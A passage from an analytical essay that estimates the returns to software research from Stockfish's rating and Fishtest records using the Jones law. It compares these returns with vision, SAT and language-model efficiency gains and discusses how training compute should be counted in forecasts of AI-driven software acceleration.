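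The reader's point about unevenness is better supported. At 70 Elo points per doubling, an idea that made chess engines a thousand times as efficient would have raised the top rating by about 700 points, and the Swedish list has no jump close to that size. SAT solving has had such jumps. On one problem in Grace's data, a 1994 solver took 311 seconds and Grasp, two years later, took 0.02 seconds, which is about 15,000 times faster. The best solver of 2008 still couldn't solve another problem in the same table within 30 minutes. The problems in the table were chosen to show rapid progress, and it isn't clear whether all the solvers ran on the same computer, but two years of faster hardware could explain only a tiny part of a 15,000-fold speedup.

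Averaging can make progress look smooth even when it comes in leaps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* partly attributes the steady progress in mixed-integer programming to this, since the measure combines many problems of varying difficulty. Each problem may go from impossible to easy within a year or two, but different problems do so in different years. An Elo rating is also an average, over thousands of games and positions. So the smooth chess record is a reasonable guide to a field's average pace, but not to when a particular task will become possible.

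Even the chess record is less smooth when measured by efficiency. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) plots how much less compute Stockfish needed over time to reach the same strength, and shows a clear jump in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

None of these comparisons measures how much extra research effort improves performance, which is what Christiano most wanted to know. Hardware and software could each account for half the progress in two fields, even if one field needed ten times as many researchers to achieve its half from software. Comparing fields on this measure requires a record of the research effort in each, which Erdil and colleagues tried to assemble for chess and several other kinds of software.

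## Estimating the returns to research from Stockfish's record

Stockfish has a record of both research results and research effort, because its developers publish ratings for successive versions and the system that tests their ideas keeps public statistics.

Erdil and colleagues used these two records to estimate the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research input. Their estimate is 0.825. Forecasters care about r because, in a simple model where AI systems do their own research, progress speeds up without limit if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

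### The Jones law

The estimate uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is efficiency, which in chess doubles when an engine needs half as much compute to play equally well. The left side of the equation is the growth rate of A. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers or experiments, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

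The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent unless research input rises. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more research happens at once. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because some researchers pursue the same ideas.

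To find the effect of a permanent increase in research, hold I constant and solve the equation:

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βθ × I^λ × t

After a long time the starting value hardly matters, and A is close to (βθ × I^λ × t)^(1/β). Doubling I then multiplies A by 2^(λ/β), so r = λ/β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2. A field with twice as many researchers would then eventually have software four times as efficient as it would otherwise have had by then. The equation also implies that if research input grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of efficiency eventually settles at r times that rate.

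### Why 1 is the threshold

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the law to a future in which AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of compute, c. More efficient systems can do more research on the same chips, so I = cA. Substituting this into the Jones law gives

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1, the growth rate rises with A and the doubling times shrink. They add up to a finite time, so efficiency in the equation becomes infinite on a definite date. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth stays exponential only if r is exactly 1.

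Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through an example with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first there is only one, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. The same computers can then run two AI researchers, and after another doubling, four. The outcome depends on how many papers each further doubling requires.

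| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if the number triples | Months | Papers needed if the number rises by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the last column, all later doublings together would take less than four more months, so efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Forethought calls this kind of acceleration a software intelligence explosion and accepts that physical limits would eventually end it. The model applies only until those limits start to matter.

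### Fitting the law to Stockfish

Erdil and colleagues first converted Stockfish's ratings into efficiency. The ratings come from regression tests, long matches in which the developers check how much the engine has improved. For a gain of E rating points, they used

efficiency factor = exp(E / 142.987)

A doubling of efficiency therefore corresponds to 142.987 × ln 2, or about 99 points, and a gain of 200 points corresponds to about a fourfold increase in efficiency. A major contributor to Stockfish recommended the constant 142.987. It agrees with the figure in *Useful data* of 1.43 points gained by making the engine 1 per cent faster in games of 60 seconds per side.

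They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest. Developers with an idea for improving Stockfish submit a changed version, and volunteers' computers play it against the current one. Test counts are available for every day, while the ratings provide 255 data points.

The ratings rise unevenly, so Erdil and colleagues added random shocks to the Jones law. They chose a family of shocks that allows occasional large upward jumps, and found the values of β and λ that made the observed record most likely. They estimated the standard errors by repeating the fit on 100 bootstrap samples.

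| | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

According to these values, doubling the number of tests per day makes progress 31 per cent faster, and each doubling of efficiency makes further progress 28 per cent slower. To keep efficiency growing at the same rate after it doubles, the project would need about 2.3 times as many tests per day. Two standard errors either side of 0.825 give a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1, so the estimate doesn't rule out returns above 1.

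The record also gives some evidence that testing matters at all. If λ were zero, a likelihood ratio test would find a relationship this strong only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted two models to the first 80 per cent of the data, one with λ set to zero and one with λ free to vary. The remaining data were about 16 times as likely under the second model as under the first. They found this evidence weaker than they would have liked, and warned that a different model could overturn it.

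The evidence from Stockfish is still better than the evidence from American productivity, which they analysed in the same way. The productivity record covers 67 years, but the number of researchers and productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. The record therefore contains about as much information for estimating β and λ separately as three independent data points. They could not show that the number of researchers had any effect. Stockfish's tests and ratings moved together much less closely, which made the two exponents easier to estimate.

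### Why dividing the growth rates gives 2.4

A quicker way to estimate r is to divide the annual growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency, 55 per cent, by that of the number of tests, 23 per cent. This gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

The division is valid only when growth has settled into its long-run pattern. If the number of tests had stayed constant, the developers would still have found improvements. Efficiency would have grown while research input did not, and the division would give an infinite r. Stockfish's record has a milder form of this problem, because part of its progress came from the research already going on at the start, but the division counts all of it as a result of the growth in research.

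The fitted exponents show that efficiency was growing well above its long-run rate. Over a ten-year period with the average growth rates above, assuming continuous compounding and no random shocks, the Jones law implies that efficiency grew at about 160 per cent a year at the start and 30 per cent at the end. If tests kept growing at 23 per cent, efficiency growth would eventually settle at 19 per cent, whereas a forecaster who relied on the estimate of 2.4 would expect it to stay at 55 per cent.

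Erdil and colleagues show that the shortcut works better when λ is large and research input keeps rising. The most recent and largest inputs then account for most of the progress, so what happened at the start matters less. Stockfish's λ of 0.39 is too small for this to happen.

### Does 99 points equal one doubling?

The constant of 142.987 is the easiest part of the estimate to check. *Useful data* recommends its figure of 1.43 points for each 1 per cent of speed only for gains of less than about 5 per cent, but Erdil and colleagues use it for gains many times larger. The page also gives a higher figure, 2.10 points, for games of ten seconds per side. By the same formula, a doubling of speed would then be worth 146 points.

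If the constant is right, eight times as much thinking time should add 297 points, or 99 per doubling. In the Stockfish project's 60-second games, it added 218 points, or 73 per doubling. Two tests of ten-second games together imply a gain of about 393 points, or 131 per doubling.

Handicap matches between versions are another check because they measure efficiency without converting ratings. The table includes hippke's match between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, along with the rating gaps from the CCRL list and the developers' own tests. The two comparisons of Stockfish 14 and 17 come from *Useful data*.

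| Versions compared | Rating gap | Gain implied by the constant | Gain measured with a handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 and 13, CCRL | 379 | 14 | 32 |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, developers' tests | 631 | 83 | 32 |
| Stockfish 14 and 17, 10-second games | 165 | 3.2 | about 6 |
| Stockfish 14 and 17, 60-second games | 164 | 3.1 | about 16 |

The constant is wrong by a factor of two to five in each row, too high in some and too low in others. The last two rows have almost the same rating gap, but Stockfish 14 needs far more extra time to catch up in the slower games, so no formula that uses only the rating gap could fit both.

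These errors matter because r depends directly on the constant. If a doubling is worth fewer points, every rating gain represents a larger gain in efficiency. The estimate of λ stays the same, β falls in proportion to the constant, and r rises. The model doesn't have to be fitted again to find the new value:

| Points per doubling | Where the figure comes from | r |
|---|---|---|
| 131 | Eight times the time, 10-second games | 0.62 |
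| 99 | The constant | 0.825 |
| 82 | The value at which r reaches 1 | 1.00 |
| 73 | Eight times the time, 60-second games | 1.13 |

The Chessprogramming wiki describes regression tests with 60 seconds per side, so the bottom row is the closest match to the ratings that Erdil and colleagues used. That row also covers a large increase in time, so we don't need to extrapolate from gains of a few per cent. On this evidence, r for Stockfish could easily be slightly above 1.

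A single constant probably doesn't fit the whole record either. In games of five seconds per side, Stockfish 7 gained 38 points from 20 per cent more time, while Stockfish 15 gained only about 25. If newer versions gain fewer points from the same extra compute, each point of progress represents a larger improvement in efficiency. A fixed constant would make recent progress look slower than it was, which would show up in the fit as ideas becoming harder to find. Correcting for this would lower β and raise r further. Measuring the handicap between successive versions directly, always under the same conditions, would avoid the conversion.

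### What a Fishtest test measures

Erdil and colleagues' choice of research input, the number of tests, is harder to check because tests represent different amounts of research. *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework*, a description on the forum TalkChess, lists several kinds of test, including matches with a fixed number of games, matches that stop once the result is clear, and runs that tune the engine's settings. The developer also chooses the time limit and the number of processor threads. Counting tests gives a short check of a small change the same weight as a long tuning run.

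Each test also uses a lot of computing, because most improvements to Stockfish are tiny and distinguishing them from luck takes many games. According to *Useful data*, a change that made the engine 0.24 per cent faster, worth about half a rating point, had an even chance of passing a test of ten-second games. In a test of 60-second games, a change had to make the engine 0.70 per cent faster to have the same chance. Volunteers' computers play all the games, and the Stockfish project describes a reliable supply of testing resources as key to the engine's progress.

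The number of tests can therefore rise because developers have more ideas, more volunteers join or volunteers' computers get faster, so it is difficult to use 0.825 as the return to human effort. If doubling the number of developers without adding computers raised the number of completed tests by 41 per cent, the return to developers alone would be half of 0.825. The same problem affects the model in which AI does the research, because fixed compute could limit the number of experiments no matter how many AI researchers there were.

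Fishtest's statistics also leave out research done elsewhere, such as work on other engines or neural networks, even though Stockfish's developers can adopt ideas from it. Erdil and colleagues discuss a similar choice between counting the people who work on the best chess engines and counting everyone who works on programs that play games. In a young field, the narrower group can grow much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so using it as the input would give a lower r for the same improvement in the engine.

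Even with a perfect count of effort, the estimate of λ could be biased, because progress may affect how much developers test. Developers may run more tests when they have just found a promising idea. Testing and progress would then rise together even if extra testing had little effect, and the fit would overestimate λ. If developers instead ran more tests when progress slowed, to find the few improvements that remained, the fit would underestimate λ.

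Economists often deal with this problem by looking for an outside event that changes the input for an unrelated reason. For example, a company might lend the Stockfish project a thousand computers because they are idle. Erdil and colleagues looked for a variable that captured this kind of change but found none with enough data, so they did not correct for the problem.

### The jump in 2020

In the Stockfish project's tournament of five-second games, Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network, was rated 174 points above Stockfish 11. The four previous versions had gained 231 points between them.

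This event influenced several choices in the analysis. Erdil and colleagues used shocks with occasional large jumps because ordinary random variation would have fitted the record badly. Even so, their simulated histories rarely contained a jump as large as the real one. When they fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, they also made sure that the jump fell in the first part. A model fitted only to the quieter years before the jump would have given it almost no probability, and its score on the later data would have depended mainly on that error.

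The jump may also have changed β. In the Jones law, a jump in efficiency makes later improvements harder to find, just as gradual progress does. But the three versions after Stockfish 12 gained 71, 77 and 74 points, while the three leading up to Stockfish 11 gained 47, 57 and 32. These figures don't establish that progress became faster, because versions do not appear at equal intervals and the number of tests also changed. But they are consistent with the network having made more improvements possible, in which case no single value of β would describe both periods. With only one jump in the record, we can't tell how often such changes happen.

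### Estimates from other software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), SAT solvers and linear programming, but with much less data. For each field, they had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on the subject.

One average rate isn't enough to determine both β and λ. Erdil and colleagues therefore started with a wide range of possible values and calculated how the data changed the probability of each. The initial 90 per cent range for r ran from 0.03 to 37.5, with a median of 1. These are the results:

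| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are higher than the estimate for Stockfish, but this doesn't show that returns to research are lower in chess. The other medians are close to the simple ratios of growth rates in the last column, where the ratio for chess is 2.4, higher than for every field except SAT solving. If Erdil and colleagues had known only Stockfish's average rate of progress, they would probably have reported an r well above 1 for chess too. A detailed record of progress in vision or reinforcement learning might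 similarly lower the estimates for those fields.

The SAT estimate is the only one whose range lies entirely above 1, but it uses the weakest measure of progress. Fichte and colleagues found that advances in software and hardware had roughly equal effects on the number of problems solved. The estimate relies on the assumption that software efficiency therefore doubled every two years, the traditional rate for computer chips, but the number of problems solved can't be converted into a doubling time.

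The ratio of growth rates for linear programming depends on how narrowly one defines the field. It is 1.5 using Koch and colleagues' ninefold gain from software, but would be 2.7 using their 50-fold gain for mixed-integer problems and the same number of researchers.

### How forecasters weigh the chess estimate

Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight than the other fields because Stockfish has the best data. It describes the result as weak evidence against an explosion driven by software alone, if AI research resembles work on chess engines. Across all five fields, it considers returns above 1 very plausible but finds no strong evidence that such an explosion would happen.

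Forethought gives most weight to computer vision, which it considers more relevant to advanced AI than the other four fields. It also estimates r for algorithms in general at about 4, by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. It warns readers to treat this figure with particular caution. Dividing growth rates in this way for Stockfish gave almost three times the fitted value.

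Forethought uses these estimates to work out a figure for AI research as a whole. It raises them because developers can also improve a model after its main training, and because better software gives AI systems new abilities as well as lower costs. It suggests that each of these could as much as double r, which leads to a best guess of about 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, which allows either outcome, because the historical gains came while researchers' supply of computing was growing. These adjustments are as large as the differences between the fields, and Forethought bases them mostly on judgement.

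The model of AI doing its own research needs a measure of running efficiency, because that determines how many AI researchers a fixed set of chips can support. Stockfish's record provides one, whereas the vision estimate measures the compute needed for training and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much practice a system needs. The vision estimate has the advantage that image recognition at least uses the same kind of technology as the AI systems that might do research, which a chess engine can't do however efficient it becomes.

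Focusing on whether r is above or below 1 can also be misleading, because the two cases would look similar for the first several doublings of efficiency. With the values fitted to Stockfish, each doubling in the self-improvement model would take only 6 per cent longer than the one before. If the first took a month, nine would fit into the first year, a gain of about 500-fold. Raising r to 1.13 by changing the constant would make each doubling 3 per cent shorter than the one before, and the two cases would eventually diverge completely. Forethought makes a related point with an example in which r is 0.7 and AI software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, although progress slows throughout.

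The threshold is also lower if compute can grow. Erdil and colleagues consider an economy that invests part of its output in more capital, which then does the research. Growth accelerates without limit if r + α is above 1, where α is the exponent that relates capital to output. With r at 0.825, any α above 0.175 would be enough. So an r slightly below 1 is evidence against an explosion only if we assume the supply of computers stays fixed.

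More estimates from historical records would face many of the same problems, since researchers rarely control how much effort goes into a field. An experiment could vary that effort deliberately, and it would be cheap to run in chess because Fishtest already distributes testing among volunteers' computers. The project could make extra computers available in randomly chosen months and compare how much the engine improved in those months and in the others. It could also pay additional developers while keeping the number of computers the same, which would separate the effect of labour from the effect of compute. An experiment on neural networks could vary the same two inputs by giving research teams different numbers of people and different computing budgets.

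## Counting training compute when an engine contains a neural network

Handicap matches don't count the compute used to train a neural network, such as the one behind Stockfish's jump in strength in 2020. Researchers who rely on these matches can therefore credit software with a gain that also depended on faster computers for training.

### How NNUE changed Stockfish

NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the letters reversed. Yu Nasu introduced the design in 2018 for shogi (Japanese chess), and a programmer known as Nodchip built it into Stockfish 10 in 2019 as a proof of concept, according to *Stockfish NNUE*. The Stockfish project adopted NNUE on 6 August 2020. The engine still used alpha-beta search, but the network could now score positions in place of a hand-written formula.

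An engine that visits millions of positions a second needs a very fast network. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains how Stockfish's network, NNUE, achieves this speed. The input is two lists of zeros and ones, one for each king. Each entry stands for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". A list has 41,024 entries, but at most 30 of them are ones, because there are at most 30 pieces on the board besides the kings. For each one, the network adds a column of 256 numbers to a running total. When a knight moves, the engine only subtracts one column and adds another. If the knight captures a piece, the engine subtracts one more column. A king move takes more work because it changes many entries.

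The totals then go through three small layers with about 17,500 weights. One evaluation takes roughly 37,000 additions and multiplications, though the network has 10.5 million weights. The calculations use small whole numbers, which an ordinary processor can handle in batches, so Stockfish doesn't need a graphics processor. The network still slowed the engine to just over 50 million positions a second, half the speed of the hand-written version, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

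The developers trained the network on millions of positions that the hand-written version of Stockfish had scored by searching ahead. Training adjusted the weights until the network's score without searching was close to the result of the search. The new engine could then score positions for the next network in the same way. Scoring each position takes thousands of evaluations, so cp4space estimates that producing the data takes orders of magnitude more compute than training on it.

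Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two large tests of the network against the hand-written formula:

| Time per side | Processor threads | Games | Elo gain | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 1 | 60,000 | 93 | 2.8 |
| 20 seconds, plus 0.2 per move | 8 | 40,000 | 89 | 4.8 |

The Elo gain is almost the same in both tests, but the network's ratio of wins to losses was much higher in the second, when both sides had more compute. The rating gap did not grow because more games in that test were drawn.

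Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* puts the gap between versions 11 and 12 at about 130 points. This is larger than the gain in the two tests partly because the developers had also retuned the rest of the engine to suit the network, as they explained at the release. The 174-point gap in the project's own tournament came from five-second games.

### Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero

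AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the same method, do much more computation on each position. Their networks estimate who will win and give each legal move a probability. Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to decide which positions to examine next. It adds positions to the search tree a few at a time, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far in the search.

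Training starts with random weights. The network and the search together choose better moves than the network would alone, so the engine plays games against itself and trains the network to imitate the search's choices. It then repeats the cycle with the improved network, without using any human games or hand-written formula.

According to cp4space, Leela evaluates about 40,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish with NNUE. The number of weights is a poor guide to this difference. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes an AlphaZero-type Go network that has about 20 million weights and takes 2 billion operations to evaluate one position. That is only twice as many weights as NNUE but more than 50,000 times as many operations per position, so node counts can't be used to compare the two kinds of engine.

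Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero have shared training data since 2021. That year, the Leela team announced in *The importance of open data* that Stockfish was using a network trained on Leela's data. According to McMonigle's *NNUE training set generation*, Leela supplied the labels for most of Stockfish 14's training positions. Czub, who had questioned whether chess software made progress of its own, called Stockfish's network a side effect of Leela's use of graphics processors. That is a fair description of the data behind Stockfish 14, but it is wrong about the network's design, which came from shogi.

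### A new network on an old computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke also estimated that Leela would play at about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium from the mid-1990s under tournament conditions. Stockfish 8 reached the same level with about half the compute. He found that networks lose more strength than classical engines on slow machines, and that a large network might not run on them at all.

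If we count only the compute used to run the engines, Leela is just a factor of two behind Stockfish 8 on this machine. But by the same estimate, a 1990s home computer running Leela would play about 150 points above Kasparov, using a network that took many millions of self-play games on modern hardware to train. In an exchange experiment, Leela's whole advantage over 1990s engines would count as better software.

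Christiano's remedy was to exclude knowledge that the old programmers didn't have enough compute to produce, and so to use Stockfish 8. But it isn't obvious that this rules out NNUE. Suppose a developer labels 100 million positions, searching 5,000 nodes for each. At the 6,200 nodes a second that hippke lists for Stockfish 8 on a 75 MHz Pentium, this would take one computer about two and a half years, or 30 computers about a month. A software company could have afforded that in 1995. Memory would have been a bigger obstacle, because the first layer's 10.5 million weights take up 21 megabytes, more than most home computers had at the time. A smaller network might have fitted, but its programmers would also have needed fast machines to test it.

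Hand-written formulas also depend partly on modern computers, which were used for the tuning that Matovic mentioned. In his November 2025 reply to Czub, John Kominek described the machines behind Stockfish's development as effectively a supercomputer, and said that nobody can fully determine which advances in hardware and software caused which. A strict version of Christiano's rule would therefore have to exclude some of Stockfish 8 too.

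The rule excludes much more in Go, where little modern progress is left to measure without the trained network. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* gave the example of KataGo, an open-source Go engine that holds a strong amateur rank (5 dan) on a public server while running on one processor core and examining a single line of play per move. The commenter said that older engines couldn't reach that rank even on large computing clusters. The commenter thought the search methods were old and most of the improvement came from hardware that made it practical to train networks.

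Christiano replied that he had seen no evidence that research on neural networks follows different rules from other software research. That is a reason to keep studying chess, but it doesn't address the objection about Go. If we exclude the network, we can measure how much programmers improved the rest of the program, which is useful in chess but omits the most important advance in Go.

### How much running compute does training replace?

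Another approach is to keep the network and measure how much running compute its training saves. Jones did this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size. The program MoHex can play it perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

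He trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved about 2,800 copies during training and rated them by playing them against one another. All the training took about 500 hours of computing on a single graphics card.

Between random and perfect play in Hex, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the time. Jones compares this to a game in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time. That game would give 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in draws, which is close to the Hex result but somewhat lower.

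During training, each search covered 64 positions. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions for networks trained on the 9×9 board. For every tenfold increase in training compute, an agent needed about a fifteenth of the running compute to play equally well. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position.

All these agents used the same code, so none had better software than another. But if a tester compared two of them and counted only the compute used to run them, the one trained with ten times as much compute would appear to have 15 times better software.

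We can use Jones's numbers to estimate when extra training saves more compute than it uses. He found that a network needing about 500,000 operations per position was large enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board. Suppose one copy of this network is trained with 10^16 operations and another with 10^17, close to the most he used. If the second searches 32 positions per move, the first needs about 480 to play equally well. The second saves about 224 million operations per move, so its savings equal the extra training compute after 400 million moves, or about ten million games. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) uses a higher figure for one of Jones's smaller networks, about 4.1 million operations per position. With that figure, the savings would equal the extra training compute after about 50 million moves.

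Training is therefore worthwhile for a program with many users, but not for one that will play a single match. Jones had expected a given gain in strength to take much less running compute than training compute, and was surprised that the two could be substituted for each other at similar rates. He suggests that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

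The rate of 15 probably doesn't apply to every game. A gain of 500 Elo multiplies the ratio of expected scores by about 18, so this ratio grows as roughly the 1.25th power of training compute. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a similar exponent, 1.3, in Jones's Hex data, but different exponents for Connect Four and Pentago, another board game, which were similar to each other. The difference from Hex could come from the games or from the networks, since Jones varied the depth and width of his networks and the later study kept depth constant.

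### Chess without search

A network that plays without any search has moved as much of the work as possible into training. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far this could go in chess, using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. To train it, they took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor 8,864 days, or about 24 years. The 75 MHz Pentium would have needed roughly 5,000 years, so Christiano's rule clearly excludes this network.

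The largest transformer, with 270 million weights, scored each legal move and played the highest-scoring one without looking at any replies. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against humans in fast games on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign in lost positions where programs play on, that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The system also used some search. When the transformer rated its top five moves as almost certain wins, Stockfish checked them and could choose among them, because the transformer sometimes wandered instead of finishing the game.

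A tournament between the programs shows how much search still adds:

| Program | No search | Search of 400 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million weights | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero (value network) | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (value network) | 2418 | 2858 |

Without search, a value network evaluates the position after each legal move, about 30 in all. Searching 400 positions takes about 13 times as many evaluations and adds 440 to 480 rating points, or around 120 per doubling of evaluations. Leela without search is nearly as strong as AlphaZero with search, so a better network gave most of the benefit of a thirteenfold increase in running compute. This resembles Jones's trade-off, but Leela's network also has a different design, so we can't attribute the whole gain to training.

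A network that plays without search can still use a lot of computation per move. A transformer does about two operations per weight for each symbol of input, and Ruoss and colleagues describe a position and a move with 79 symbols, so scoring 30 moves takes about 1.3 trillion operations. With the same number of operations, NNUE could evaluate about 35 million positions, which is roughly how many Stockfish searches per move in ordinary rating-list games. The comparison is rough because graphics processors do these operations much faster than ordinary processors, and because Stockfish also spends time on the search itself.

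Later in 2024, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, presented a transformer designed specifically for chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions of it beat their own transformers of similar size while using fewer operations. In one fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break down, the 240-million-weight version found the only move that held the draw and correctly judged the position as drawn. Better design can therefore also reduce the compute needed to run a network, although the two projects trained on different data.

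### Recounting Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 gives eight doublings of progress, three from the faster computer and five from software, so software's share is 63 per cent. But Stockfish 13 has a neural network and Stockfish 3 doesn't, so some of the five software doublings depended on training compute.

The network added 93 points in ten-second games when the Stockfish project adopted it. That gain equals 0.7 doublings at the project's own rate for games of that length, about 131 points per doubling, and 1.5 doublings at the average rate in hippke's matches, 63 points per doubling. Doggers's figure of 130 points between versions 11 and 12 would equal 2.1 doublings at hippke's rate. The last column below counts these doublings as compute instead of software.

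| Points credited to the network | Points per doubling | Doublings from the network | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 63% |
| 93 | 131 | 0.7 | 54% |
| 93 | 63 | 1.5 | 44% |
| 130 | 63 | 2.1 | 37% |

The lower figures understate software's share, because Nasu's design was a software advance that training compute alone would not have produced. The true share lies between them and 63 per cent. Christiano's rule would remove the network's contribution from the total instead of counting it as compute. In the third row, that leaves software with 3.5 of 6.5 doublings, or 54 per cent.

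Which figure to use depends on the question. Someone choosing an engine for a 2013 computer benefits from all five doublings, because the developers have already trained the network and can share it almost for free. A forecaster who wants to know what more researchers could have achieved with the computers of 2013 should use a lower figure. To find out how much lower, a tester could train a network of the same design with only the compute available in 2013 and measure how many of the 93 points remained.

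The same calculation would be harder for Stockfish 14. Stockfish's developers put that version at least 400 points ahead of Stockfish 7, a top engine of 2016, and partly credited its improved network to their collaboration with Leela. A full count would have to include some of the compute used for Leela's self-play games. Leela's volunteers had already generated those games for their own engine, so Stockfish's share of that compute could be anything from almost none to all of it.

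## Making the same measurement on neural networks

Every chess measurement has a counterpart for neural networks, with training compute in place of nodes per move, a test score in place of a rating, and two ways of building and training a network in place of two engines. These measurements are harder to make because a large training run costs millions of dollars and nobody can repeat it overnight the way hippke repeated his matches. Researchers have therefore worked mostly from historical records and run controlled experiments only on very small networks.

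### Training to a fixed score

A chess tester can fix a level of play and measure how much compute each engine needs to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applies the same method to image recognition. It uses the accuracy of AlexNet, a network that won a well-known photo classification contest in 2012, as the fixed level. Seven years later, researchers could train a network to that accuracy with 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

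This resembles Christiano's old-computer match, because both apply modern methods to an old task. Hardly anyone in 2019 was still trying to match AlexNet, so the 44-fold gain leaves out any improvement the newer methods made at higher accuracies. Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halves every nine months, a figure cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Their 95 per cent range of 4 to 25 months includes the older figure, so the two estimates don't clearly disagree.

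GPT-2's performance provides a similar fixed level for language models. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match it by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year. The paper adds that a fuller account would also consider what models can do in practice and how the gain depends on scale.

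### A regression on the historical record

Thompson and colleagues fitted chess ratings to computing power. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues did something similar for language models, but they also included a term for better algorithms. Their measure of performance was the loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They started from a standard equation for the loss of a model with N weights trained on D pieces of text, and let the value of each weight and each piece of text grow with the date:

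L = E + A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, t is time in years, and A, B, α and β are constants. The rates g and h describe algorithmic progress. If g is 0.5, a network built a year from now performs like one built today with 65 per cent more weights.

A developer who waits t years can reach the same loss with a network smaller by a factor of e^(gt) and a text collection smaller by a factor of e^(ht). Training a network with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^((g+h)t).

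The equation, fitted to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. Algorithms therefore became about 2.7 times more efficient each year, or 20,000 times over ten years. Gundlach and colleagues put the total algorithmic gain at 22,000 times and the growth in actual compute at seven orders of magnitude. Together these amount to about 38 doublings of effective compute, of which algorithms supplied about 14, or 38 per cent. That share is within the third to two thirds found in chess and the other search programs.

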